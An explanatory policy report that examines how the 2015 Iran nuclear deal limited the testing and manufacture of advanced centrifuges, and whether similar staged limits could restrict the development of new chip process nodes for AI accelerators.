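# Limits on testing advanced centrifuges in the Iran nuclear deal as a model for restricting the development of new chip processes

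## Uranium centrifuges, chip processes and the idea of limiting tests

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited Iran's production of enriched uranium in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. It also let Iran develop better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but only certain models, in small numbers and on a fixed timetable. Some proposals for slowing the development of advanced AI would restrict research on better ways of making computer chips, and the JCPOA's limits on centrifuge development are an example of how governments might write such a restriction. Whether a similar approach would work for chips depends on the details of both technologies.

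### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and so powers both reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share. A typical power reactor needs 3 to 5 percent and a weapon 80 to 95 percent, according to Oelrich and Barzashka's *How a Centrifuge Works*. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so enrichment has to rely on their small difference in weight.

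A gas centrifuge uses that difference. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at moderate temperatures, into a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The rotor sits in a vacuum casing and spins the gas at speeds that can exceed 60,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules collect near the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the axis. A circulating flow along the length of the tube then carries the two fractions to opposite ends, where fixed scoops draw them off.

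A single pass through a centrifuge enriches uranium very little. In an example from *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, one machine raises the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.71 percent to 0.87 percent. Plants therefore connect centrifuges by pipes into a cascade. Each stage sends its enriched output to the next stage and its depleted output back to the previous one, and many machines run in parallel within a stage to handle enough gas. An eleven-stage cascade of the machines in Whitaker's example produces reactor fuel enriched to nearly 3 percent.

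Engineers measure the work of a machine or a plant in separative work units (SWU), an abstract unit based on a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. The separative work in a job is the mass of the product times its value, plus the same figure for the waste, minus the same figure for the feed. Making 1 kg of 3 percent uranium from about 6 kg of natural uranium takes 3.8 SWU, and making 1 kg at 90 percent takes about 200. By Whitaker's rules of thumb, the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, while the fuel for a large power reactor takes 100,000 to 150,000 SWU every year.

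So a plant big enough to fuel a single reactor could make material for 20 to 30 bombs a year. Oelrich and Barzashka point out that it could do this with the same centrifuges, by changing only the piping between them. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes over 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapon grade, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, so a stock of partly enriched uranium matters as much as the centrifuges.

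### What a better centrifuge changes

The number of centrifuges a plant needs is its total capacity divided by the capacity of each machine, which depends mainly on the speed and length of the rotor. The physicist Paul Dirac showed that a machine's theoretical maximum capacity is proportional to the rotor's length and to the fourth power of the speed at its rim (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, *Physics Today*, 2008), though in real machines the dependence on speed is closer to the square. The rotor's strength relative to its weight limits its speed, and designers have moved from aluminium to special steels to carbon fibre. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) lists machines with capacities from 0.44 SWU a year, for a design of the 1940s and 1950s, to 330 SWU a year, for an American design of the 2000s.

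Iran's own models, from the IR-1 to the IR-9, span a narrower range. The capacities below come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). The last column divides 5,000 SWU, the work needed for one bomb's worth of material, by each capacity.

| Model | SWU per machine per year | Machines needed for 5,000 SWU in a year |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 0.8 | about 6,250 |
| IR-2m, IR-4 | 4–5 | 1,000–1,250 |
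| IR-6 | 6–10 | 500–830 |
| IR-8 | 16–24 | 210–310 |
| IR-9 | 34–50 | 100–150 |

The table's upper figures from the IR-6 onward are Iranian claims, and they may use a variant of the unit that inflates them by nearly half. Using IAEA data from May 2025, Rob Goldston calculated that a cascade of 175 IR-6s produces 912 SWU a year, or 5.2 per machine, which is below the table's low estimate. At that rate, one IR-6 still replaces six or seven IR-1s.

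Advanced centrifuges need less space to do the same work, so a plant that uses them is easier to hide. Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, estimate that the IR-2m does the IR-1's work in about a fifth of the space. About 3,000 IR-2m or IR-6 machines would fit into 32,000 square feet, roughly the area of two professional hockey rinks. Starting from natural uranium, they could make the material for five warheads in 20 months with the IR-2m or 10 months with the IR-6. Centrifuge plants of any type are hard to find. Wood, Glaser and Kemp put the power use of a typical one at about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food-service business, and the gas that leaks out is too faint to detect more than a few kilometres away. Analysts call the use of a secret plant "sneakout".

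In a breakout, a government openly abandons the limits and races to make one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium in plants that inspectors already know about. Breakout time is how long that would take. The Iran deal let Iran keep 5,060 IR-1s at its main enrichment plant. At 0.8 SWU a year each, those machines would need about fifteen months to do 5,000 SWU on natural uranium. The same number of IR-6s, at Goldston's rate, would need about ten weeks.

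This arithmetic is crude. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that real estimates also depend on how much enriched uranium is already in stock, how quickly operators can reconfigure the cascades, and how many machines break. Breakout time also excludes the time needed to build the bomb itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) calls the concept an inaccurate measure of Iran's weapons capability, because the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant. Negotiators used it anyway because it combined many technical limits into one number. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, explained their one-year target as the time other governments would need to organise a response.

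### The bargain of 2015

Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The US State Department told a member of Congress in a letter that the deal was "not a signed document" but a set of political commitments, according to Weybrecht's *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (2015). The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Iran agreed to shrink and cap its enrichment programme and admit closer inspection, and the other parties agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions on oil, banking and trade. By January 2016, when sanctions relief began, Iran had disposed of 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's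 *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016). The Obama administration estimated that breakout time was two to three months during the talks, according to Lewis's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal*. The Congressional Research Service puts it at a year or more under the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

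### From transistor to AI chip

The basic part of a chip is the transistor, a microscopic switch that uses one electrical signal to turn another on or off. Billions of transistors, wired together, do arithmetic and store data. A chip factory, or fab, builds them on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. The fab repeatedly deposits thin films of material, patterns them and etches parts of them away, in many hundreds of steps that take months. The finished wafer is cut into dies, each of which is one chip. Some dies have defects that stop them from working, and the share that work is called the yield.

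Lithography machines create a chip's patterns by projecting a shrunken image of a patterned plate, the mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer detail. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous technology. Leading fabs buy their EUV machines from one company, ASML of the Netherlands.

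A process node is a generation of the complete process for manufacturing chips, with a name such as "3 nm" or "2 nm". The number once corresponded to a measurable length on the chip but is now only a label, so a limit on nodes would have to define them by something other than their names. A new node typically packs more transistors into each square millimetre, uses less energy per operation, or both. The next node is the first generation not yet in volume production.

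An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers. One example is Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, whose main die measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the die on a process of the 5 nm family, printing the finest layers with EUV light, and more than 60 fit on a wafer. Because the die can compute faster than ordinary memory can deliver data, TSMC mounts it next to stacks of fast memory on a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. This technique, called advanced packaging, connects dies and memory stacks so closely that they work as one large chip. Some later accelerators also join two big computing dies, so packaging can make a chip more powerful even when the node stays the same.

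Chipmaking, like uranium enrichment, has a dual-use problem. The same process node that makes AI accelerators also makes processors for phones and laptops, much as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb.

### Limits on quantity and limits on quality

A country's enrichment capacity is the number of its centrifuges multiplied by the output of each, and its AI computing capacity is roughly the number of its accelerators multiplied by the speed of each. Governments can hold down either total by limiting the number of machines or by limiting how good the next machines may become.

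The Iran deal limited both the number of centrifuges and the models Iran could test. In the EEAS text of *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, one paragraph caps the main plant at 5,060 IR-1s, and a separate set of paragraphs lists the centrifuge models that Iran may test but leaves computer modelling unrestricted. The deal needed both limits because a cap of 5,060 machines of any model would have allowed Iran to swap in IR-6s and increase its capacity more than sixfold. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the negotiators also planned for Iran to start deploying advanced machines in years 11 to 13 while keeping its overall capacity the same.

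For chips, a cap on the number of accelerators a company may make each year would limit quantity, while a rule against bringing the next node into production would limit quality. Any limit on research is also a limit on quality, because research changes what the next machine can do without changing the number of existing machines.

Quality is harder to control than quantity. Inspectors can count centrifuges, and a government that has installed too many can remove them, but it cannot undo what its engineers have learned. The Congressional Research Service reports that US officials judged Iran's breakout time would have stayed below a year even if the country had returned to full compliance after its later work on advanced centrifuges, because of the knowledge its engineers had gained by running them. Voûte and Lincy also regard part of that gain as permanent. A limit on quality therefore has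 to take effect before engineers gain that knowledge, when nobody yet knows for certain how well the new machine will work.

A ban on research would be the simplest limit, but it would also stop the civilian work that the technology supports. The alternative is to limit tests by stage. New centrifuges are tested in progressively larger groups before they are used for full-scale enrichment. With the IR-1, as Voûte and Lincy recount, Iranian engineers tested single machines until 2003, moved on to cascades of 10 and 20 machines in February 2006, completed a cascade of 164 in March of that year, and by November 2007 were enriching uranium in a unit of 18 cascades. The early stages taught the engineers a good deal but gave them almost no enrichment capacity, since ten IR-1s would need some 600 years to do 5,000 SWU. A chip process also develops in stages, from simulation through test wafers to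 volume production.

Whether a rule can stop development partway, allowing research but preventing a usable capability, depends largely on how much time separates the stages. Iran took years to go from its first single machine to a small cascade, then about a month to go from the small cascade to a full one. A limit that permits everything up to a last step that quick may delay a usable capability very little.

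## What the Iran deal let Iran test, and when

Paragraphs 32 to 43 of the deal's Annex I cover centrifuge research. They specify which models Iran could test, the maximum number of machines in each test and where the tests could happen, and they forbid Iran to keep the uranium that the test machines enriched. Most of these limits last ten years. Under paragraph 1, the years count from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, so year 8 ended in January 2024 and year 10 in January 2026.

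David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, argued to the US Senate during the talks for limits on testing advanced centrifuges. In *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, Albright (2014) cited Iran's claim that its newest design, the IR-8, would do sixteen times the work of an IR-1. At that rate, 1,125 IR-8s could replace the 18,000 IR-1s Iran then had, and the smaller plant would be easier to hide, as would the workshops and imports needed for it. He wanted research confined to machines no better than the IR-2m for the whole life of a deal. He argued that Iran would lose nothing commercially, because its enriched uranium could not compete with that of the big exporters for decades. The negotiators accepted weaker limits, which let Iran go on developing the IR-6 and the IR-8 at a pace the deal controlled.

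### The permitted tests

Paragraph 32 divides Iran's advanced centrifuges into models Iran could test with uranium and models it could only test mechanically, which normally means spinning them empty. Iran could not build or test any model not named in the deal.

| Model | Kind of test | Largest number | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | Mechanical only | Two single machines | January 2016 |
| IR-4 | With uranium | One single machine and a cascade of up to 10 | January 2016 |
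| IR-5 | With uranium | One single machine | January 2016 |
| IR-6 | With uranium | Single machines and "intermediate cascades" | January 2016 |
| | | Up to 30 machines | July 2024 |
| IR-6s | Mechanical only | Two single machines | January 2016 |
| IR-7 | Mechanical only | Two single machines | January 2016 |
| IR-8 | With uranium | Single machines and "intermediate cascades" | January 2016 |
| | | Up to 30 machines | July 2024 |

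Iran could also run mechanical tests on up to two single machines of each of the four models that it could test with uranium.

These limits cut back the testing Iran was already doing on the IR-2m and the IR-4. Before the deal, Iran was running a cascade of 164 machines of each type at its pilot plant at Natanz. Paragraphs 33 and 34 let it finish those tests by Implementation Day, then required it to remove the machines and store them under IAEA monitoring.

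The published text is vague about IR-6 and IR-8 testing in the first eight and a half years, before the 30-machine tests begin. It allows "intermediate cascades", reached "in a logical sequence", but does not give their size. The sizes are in Iran's long-term enrichment plan, a separate document that paragraph 52 commits Iran to follow. The parties never published the plan, but the Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes it section by section. Under the plan, Iran would test roughly 10 IR-6s and then roughly 20, for about equal periods. The IR-8, which had never run with uranium, would spend a year in mechanical tests and then be tested in groups of 1, 3, roughly 10 and roughly 20 machines, again for equal periods.

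If those stages fill the eight and a half years, the IR-6 stays at about ten machines until the spring of 2020, and each IR-8 stage lasts nearly two years. Going from ten IR-6 machines to twenty would then take about four years. Iran's engineers took the same step with the IR-1 in a week in 2006, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2007).

The deal's limit of 30 machines was looser for better centrifuges, which may need fewer stages to reach the same enrichment and so can form a full cascade with fewer machines. Iran planned full cascades of up to 150 IR-6s or up to 84 IR-8s, so 30 machines made up a fifth of a full IR-6 cascade and more than a third of a full IR-8 cascade. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Centrifuge Research and Development Limitations on Iran* (2014) had proposed capping test cascades at a fixed share of a production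 cascade. Iran's IR-1 test cascades had about 20 machines and its IR-1 production cascades had 164 to 174, a ratio of about 0.12. At that ratio, the proposal would have allowed test cascades of about 18 IR-6s or 10 IR-8s.

Tests of one model can also weaken a limit on a similar model. The only difference Voûte and Lincy could find between the IR-2m and the IR-4 was that the bellows, a flexible joint between the two sections of the rotor, is steel in the IR-2m and carbon fibre in the IR-4. Iran could not run the IR-2m with uranium for ten years, but much of what its engineers learned from running the IR-4 with uranium would apply to the IR-2m too. The Institute for Science and International Security found nothing in the plan or the published text to stop Iran from working on higher rotor speeds for the IR-4, and expected the IR-2m to benefit.

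For 15 years, the deal also let Iran test centrifuges with uranium only at the pilot plant, and run mechanical tests only there and at a research centre in Tehran. The pilot plant's hall had room for six cascades of 164 machines, according to NTI's *Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant (PFEP)*, and paragraphs 41 and 42 of the deal required Iran to refit it line by line. Iran had to remove the rotors from the IR-1s in one line and inject epoxy resin into the pipes. It had to strip the pipework from another line and leave the space empty until its research needed it. Two more lines got new pipework suited to single machines and small cascades "instead of full scale testing", so Iran would have had to change the pipework before it could run a full cascade there.

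### What each stage of testing teaches

Spinning a single machine empty shows whether the rotor survives. A long rotor bends and vibrates at certain critical speeds, which it must pass through to reach its working speed. The bellows let it flex at those speeds. A magnetic bearing holds the top of the rotor without touching it, and the bottom turns on a pin with minimal friction. Very small flaws can destroy the machine. La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges* quotes Gholamreza Aghazadeh, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, who blamed early breakdowns on microbes that technicians' hands had left inside the machines. The microbes weighed enough to unbalance the rotor and reduce the centrifuge to powder. The Washington Institute considers the trade-off between length, speed and destructive vibration the main challenge in centrifuge design, so mechanical tests alone can show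 much about whether a design works.

Once engineers feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a centrifuge, they can measure how much it enriches and see whether its parts resist the gas, which is highly corrosive. Before that, they have only a theoretical figure for its capacity. The IR-6's theoretical capacity is 8.1 SWU a year, and single machines and small cascades achieved 6.8, according to officials who spoke to the Institute for Science and International Security.

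In a cascade, the operators also have to control the flow of gas through the whole group. American studies from around 1960, collected by the National Security Archive, treated this as an important technical problem in its own right. Operators first test this control in a small cascade of about ten machines. An intermediate cascade of 20 or 30 machines adds more stages and builds up running time faster.

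Testing centrifuges in a production cascade shows how they will perform in a plant, where each machine usually produces less than it does alone. In full cascades, the IR-2m and the IR-4 achieved 3.7 and 3.8 SWU a year, about 80 percent of their theoretical capacity and less than they had achieved in smaller groups. The IR-6 fell further short. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development*, put its output at about half the theoretical value for a single machine and two thirds of what they had expected from a production cascade.

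Only a large group of machines gives a reliable failure rate in a reasonable time. If one centrifuge in twenty fails each year, a ten-machine cascade would average one failure every two years, too few to tell a bad design from bad luck, while a cascade of 164 would average about eight a year. The American company USEC had to run a 120-machine cascade at commercial specifications until it had built up 20 machine-years of operation, according to Exchange Monitor's *USEC Meets Final Three Milestones in American Centrifuge Program*. That takes two months with 120 machines and would take two years with ten.

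Some faults are in the plant rather than the centrifuges. A circuit breaker failure at USEC's test cascade in June 2011 revealed problems in how the plant coped with a loss of power. The company later cut the external supply to 120 running machines without warning to check that it had fixed those problems, as Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Vol. 7 No. 1* reports. USEC's programme followed the same order as Iran's. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *USEC Inc. Gas Centrifuge*, the company planned to test individual machines, then run a "lead cascade" of up to 240 to see how reliable the machines and their supporting systems were, and then build a commercial plant.

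The Iran deal did not let Iran test advanced centrifuges in production-scale cascades. According to the chapter *Uranium* in the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, removing the two 164-machine cascades stopped Iran from experimenting at that scale for ten years. The restriction came late for the IR-2m and the IR-4, since Iran had installed a full IR-2m cascade in October 2011 and a full IR-4 cascade by November 2013. Iran had never run the IR-6 or the IR-8 at that scale.

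Albright's institute, the Institute for Science and International Security, came to think that the deal's limits applied too late in a centrifuge's development. Its 2021 report, *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*, argues that the critical step is going from a single machine to a small cascade, a step the deal allowed for the IR-6 and the IR-8 from the first year. The report concludes that the only way to truly limit centrifuge research is to stop it completely, or at least suspend it.

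The history of Iran's machines gives some support to each view. Iran tested small cascades of the IR-2m and IR-4 in early 2009, then took more than two years to install a full IR-2m cascade and more than four to install a full IR-4 cascade, so the last step was not always as quick as it had been with the IR-1. Some of that time probably went into making the machines. But a government that wants one bomb can tolerate breakdowns that would ruin a commercial operator. The IR-1 breaks often and runs well below its theoretical capacity, yet it produced most of Iran's low-enriched uranium. Denying Iran a production cascade kept it from knowing how well an IR-6 plant would work, but did less to keep it from building one that worked poorly.

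### Testing without keeping the product

Paragraph 32 required Iran to do its research "in a manner that does not accumulate enriched uranium". A centrifuge cannot run normally with uranium gas and not enrich it, so the deal dealt with what happened to the gas afterwards. No uranium disappears on the way through a machine. If F kilograms of feed contain a share x of uranium-235, and the machine turns them into P kilograms of enriched gas at share p and W kilograms of depleted gas at share w, then

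F = P + W and Fx = Pp + Ww.

Mixing the two streams therefore gives back F kilograms at the original share x. For example, 100 kg of natural uranium at 0.71 percent might become 50 kg at 0.87 percent and 50 kg at 0.55 percent. Recombining them gives 100 kg at 0.71 percent again and undoes all the separative work.

Each cascade's enriched and depleted gas leaves through large collecting pipes called headers. For the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, paragraph 39 required Iran to join the two headers with welded pipework so that nobody could draw off either stream, and the IAEA checked the result. To get enriched uranium from a welded system, someone would have to cut into the pipe and rebuild it, rather than just turn a valve.

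The engineers lost very little by mixing the streams back together, because they could still measure the enrichment beforehand. Iran had worked in much the same way before the deal, feeding natural uranium to its test machines in 2013 without withdrawing any product. USEC did so too, though no treaty required it. Its lead cascade ran in what the NRC calls recycle mode, and enriched uranium left it only in small samples. A research cascade exists to produce data, and its uranium is a by-product. The rule could therefore strictly limit uranium without strictly limiting research, but this meant it did nothing to slow Iran's learning.

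### How much the test machines could enrich

The small size of the tests already kept their output low, but estimates of how low differ because they depend on what each model can do in a working cascade. The Institute for Science and International Security's 2021 survey gives 3.3 SWU a year for the IR-4 and about 5.25 for the IR-6, while Iran Watch uses 4 and about 6.6. Iran Watch calculated its IR-6 figure from the amount of feed that two IR-6 cascades had to supply to other machines in 2022. If Albright and Burkhard are right about the IR-6's shortfall, its true value could be nearer 4. The IR-8 figure of 13 is the least reliable, because the Institute calculated it in 2016, before the machine had enriched any uranium, by taking 80 percent of a theoretical 16.2.

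The 5,060 IR-1s that Iran kept at its main plant produce 0.8 SWU each a year, or 4,048 SWU in total. Dividing that total by the annual output of a better machine gives the number needed to replace them. For the IR-6, that is 4,048 / 5.25, or about 770. The last two columns of the table show how much ten machines could produce in a year and how long they would take to produce 5,000 SWU, roughly the amount needed to make one bomb from natural uranium.

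| Model | SWU per machine per year | Machines to match 5,060 IR-1s | SWU from ten machines in a year | Years for ten machines to do 5,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.8 | 5,060 | 8 | 625 |
| IR-4 | 3.3–4 | 1,010–1,230 | 33–40 | 125–150 |
| IR-6 | 5.25–6.6 | 610–770 | 53–66 | 76–95 |
| IR-8 | 13 | about 310 | 130 | 38 |

A cascade of ten IR-6s would need most of a century to make the material for one bomb. Thirty IR-6s, the most the deal allowed Iran to run from July 2024, would need 25 to 32 years, and thirty IR-8s would need about 13. Iran Watch assumes a bomb that takes somewhat less uranium and puts the work required at about 3,900 SWU, which shortens all these times by a fifth.

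Starting from partly enriched uranium would shorten these times much more. From 5 percent material, Iran Watch's figures come to about 1,200 SWU per bomb, or some three years' work for thirty IR-8s. But one bomb would take 427 kg of that material, and the deal allowed Iran to hold only 300 kg, at no more than 3.67 percent. The ban on keeping the product, the stockpile cap and the limit on numbers each made the test machines nearly useless for a breakout. The limits still had to restrict what Iran could later do with a proven design. If its engineers could show with 30 machines that the IR-6 worked, about 770 more IR-6s would double the main plant's capacity.

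### New designs and foreign partners

Paragraph 43 let Iran, including its universities, design new types of centrifuge without approval, using computer models and simulations. For ten years, though, a project could move on to a physical prototype for mechanical testing only after a full presentation to the Joint Commission and with its approval. The commission, made up of the deal's parties, approved exceptions and settled disputes.

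This placed the approval requirement at a stage where inspectors would have something to look for. A prototype needs a rotor, bearings and a test stand, while a simulation runs on an ordinary computer and leaves little trace. The paragraph sets no standard for the Joint Commission's decision, so the other parties could refuse a project for any reason or none. It also let Iran collect finished designs while it waited. From November 2019, after it had begun to exceed the limits, Iran installed seven types of centrifuge that its plan had not included. The Institute for Science and International Security took the speed of the installation as a sign that development had continued while the deal was in force.

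Iran might have avoided the limits on testing by having someone else build or test the centrifuge, but paragraph 73 of the deal covers that case. For 15 years, Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval to work on enrichment, including research, with another country or any foreign organisation. It also needed approval to export enrichment equipment and technology, so it could not send a design abroad for testing and bring back the results without the Commission's agreement.

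### Making the machines

After testing a centrifuge, a country still has to build it in quantity, and paragraphs 61 to 63 slowed that step separately. In general, Iran could make only the centrifuges and parts that its permitted enrichment and research required. It had to replace broken IR-1s with some of the thousands in storage. It could make new ones only if that stock fell to 500, and then no faster than the old ones broke.

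The restriction on the IR-6 and the IR-8 loosened in two steps. From the end of year 8, Iran could make up to 200 of each a year, but without rotors. The rotor needs the strongest materials and the most precise work, so Iran would have been stockpiling the easier components, which are the casing and some fittings. After year 10, it could make complete machines at the same rate and keep them in monitored storage until it needed them under its plan. The Institute for Science and International Security saw the rotorless period as a chance for Iran to open and test its factories before much larger production.

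At 200 a year, Iran would need nearly four years to make the 770 IR-6s that match its IR-1s. Including the machines made without rotors in years 9 and 10, Iran would be allowed to make 1,000 of each type by the end of year 13, which is consistent with the estimate in *Uranium*. Even after the test limits ended, the manufacturing limit would therefore have slowed the installation of a fully proven design.

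Iran's production had to be "consistent with" its plan, but neither document defines the phrase. By August 2016, Iran and other parties disagreed about how many spare parts this allowed Iran to make.

### Years 11 to 13

After year 10, the unpublished plan replaces the published test limits. In year 11, Iran would begin taking IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges out of storage and using them to enrich uranium, while phasing out the IR-1s. By the end of year 13, it would have installed between 2,500 and 3,500 of the newer centrifuges, at a roughly even pace. The number would depend on their performance as measured by the IAEA. Iran could install 3,500 if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. Between those levels, the number would fall in proportion as performance rose, keeping the total near 12,500 SWU a year.

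That formula limits output instead of the number of machines, but it has a gap for machines with high output. If Iran raised the IR-4's output to 6 SWU a year, it could still install 2,500 of them, for a total of 15,000 SWU a year. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that this gave Iran a reason to spend the first ten years increasing rotor speeds.

Under the plan, Iran would keep testing up to 30 each of the IR-6 and IR-8 until the middle of year 12, then move to production scale with a full cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and another of up to 84 IR-8s. It would also begin installing IR-8 infrastructure in the main plant in year 11. So the deal kept Iran from running full cascades of its best machines for about eleven and a half years, somewhat longer than the ten years in the published text.

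Sources disagree about when year 11 begins. According to the Associated Press report *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, Iran would replace its centrifuges with advanced models from January 2027, eleven years after Implementation Day. Elana DeLozier of the Washington Institute gives the same date. A report on the news site SpaceWar says the limits on building and testing centrifuges end after ten years, which means January 2026.

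The two dates for the start of year 11 come from different ways of counting. If year 1 starts on Implementation Day, year 11 starts after ten years, in January 2026. The later date, January 2027, assumes year 11 starts after eleven years. The Institute for Science and International Security mixes the two methods, since it places August 2016 in the first year but starts year 11 in 2027. The first method fits the documents better. Annex I's limits run "for 10 years" from January 2016, and the plan's period for years 11 to 13 directly follows its period for years 8 to 10. If year 11 started in January 2027, neither the published test limits nor the plan's schedule would cover 2026.

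On either count, the plan would have shortened breakout time considerably. The Institute for Science and International Security added the two full cascades of IR-6s and IR-8s, at 975 and 1,092 SWU a year, to the 12,500 from the IR-2ms and IR-4s. The total of 14,567 is about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s, so a breakout time of twelve months would fall to about four by the end of year 13. This estimate is simple scaling, and the Institute acknowledged that it may be too low. The estimate also doesn't fit the Arms Control Association's account, in which Iran would introduce advanced machines during these years without increasing its overall capacity.

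The twelve-month breakout estimate assumed that Iran would leave its IR-2m centrifuges in storage. If Iran reinstalled them, which the Institute thought likely, breakout time would be seven months from the start of the deal. Storing the machines instead of destroying them made the limit on advanced centrifuges quicker to reverse.

The plan ends with year 13. *Document Shows Less Limits on Iran Nuke Work* (Jahn, 2016) reports that Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, said Iran could then install any number of advanced centrifuges. The Institute read Annex I as limiting production of the IR-6 and the IR-8 to 200 of each a year through year 15. The caps on Iran's uranium stock and enrichment level also ran until then. *Uranium* records disagreement among its contributors about breakout time in year 15. Some expected it to return to its 2015 level of two to three months, and others expected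 a few weeks if Iran perfected its best machines.

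## How the research limits fared from 2016 to 2026

Iran kept to the limits on centrifuge research from January 2016 until September 2019, apart from disputes over a few machines and one kind of test. It then abandoned them all, sixteen months after the United States left the deal. By then, the test limits had been in force for less than four of their planned ten years.

### Tests and disputes under the deal

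The parties first had to agree on a definition of each centrifuge model, because Iran could otherwise have fitted a better rotor to a permitted model and kept the old name. On the day the limits took effect, the IAEA (2016) reported that Iran had supplied a template describing eight models, with definitions that the other parties had accepted. The Joint Commission later clarified other parts of the deal. By January 2017 the IAEA had given its member states nine documents of clarifications, which all the parties had endorsed.

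The IAEA published little about the tests themselves. It usually reported that Iran had used centrifuges "within the limits defined in the JCPOA", wording that the Carnegie Endowment (2017) quotes. Its quarterly report from May 2019, a year after the US withdrawal, gives a count of centrifuges by model (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2019).

| Model | Machines Iran was testing with uranium | What the deal and Iran's plan allowed at that date |
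|---|---|---|
| IR-4 | up to 11 | one single machine and a cascade of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | 1 | 1 |
| IR-6 | up to 10, out of up to 33 installed | single machines and a cascade of "roughly 10" |
| IR-8 | 1 | 3 |

Testing of the IR-8 centrifuge started on schedule. Iran's plan set aside the first year for mechanical tests, and on 28 January 2017 Iran announced that it had fed uranium gas into an IR-8, according to The Iran Primer. More than two years later, Iran was still testing only one IR-8, although its plan by then allowed three.

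The best-known dispute was over the word "roughly". Iran's plan allowed a cascade of "roughly 10" IR-6s. Iran ran as many as 13, according to the Carnegie Endowment, or 13 to 15, according to Albright (2017), in *Update on Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits*. Albright took "roughly 10" to mean ten plus or minus one, but the Carnegie Endowment thought "roughly" had no obvious meaning. It reported that even the Western parties had disagreed before settling on 11, the lowest limit anyone had proposed, though Albright gives the Western limit as 10. Iran complied with the Western limit but never accepted this interpretation of "roughly".

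The extra machines probably taught Iran little. If one machine in twenty fails each year, going from ten machines to thirteen shortens the average wait for a breakdown only from two years to about eighteen months. The Carnegie Endowment also judged that running thirteen machines for a short period would not have meaningfully sped up the research.

A second dispute concerned spare machines. By August 2017 Iran had built eight IR-8s, although it was allowed to run only one with uranium, and its plan did not mention keeping spares. The IR-8 has four rotor tubes joined by three carbon-fibre bellows, and the IR-6 has two tubes and one bellows. The bellows kept failing, and the dispute ended for a time because Iran lost all but one of its IR-8s and many of its IR-6s. Albright called the result "accidental compliance", and warned that Iran could replace the machines within months and use the breakages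 to justify making many more.

The dispute resumed in 2019, when inspectors counted up to 33 installed IR-6s. The IAEA dropped its phrase about "limits" and wrote only that Iran had used centrifuges "specified in the JCPOA". *Iran's centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog*, an Associated Press report in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, noted that the deal did not let Iran test 30 IR-6s until eight and a half years had passed. Iran was running only ten of the 33 with uranium, so whether it had broken the limit depended on whether idle machines in a test hall counted as part of a test. The IAEA and Iran were still discussing the question when Iran stopped observing the research limits three months later.

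The parties also disagreed about what counted as mechanical testing. A workshop that makes rotors has to spin them to check their quality, and the deal permitted this. Albright reported an allegation that Iran was using these checks at a site in Tehran to run more mechanical tests of the IR-8 than the deal allowed, and repeated it to Congress in October 2017 (Albright 2017). The dispute was open in late August 2017, and its outcome remains unclear. The dispute would have been hard to settle by counting machines, because the same spin can both check a rotor's quality and test its design. The parties would have needed to limit how long or how fast a rotor could spin during a quality check.

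Inspectors had more success with materials. In 2017 Albright complained that Iran would not let them test carbon fibre it had bought before the deal took effect. By May 2019 the IAEA had reported sampling and testing the fibre in the rotor tubes Iran was making.

Outsiders could follow little of this at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security complained in its *Analysis of the IAEA’s Sixth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* that the IAEA gave no information about the IR-6 count, the surplus rotor parts or the quality checks. Governments in the Joint Commission had more information, but the public had to rely on leaks.

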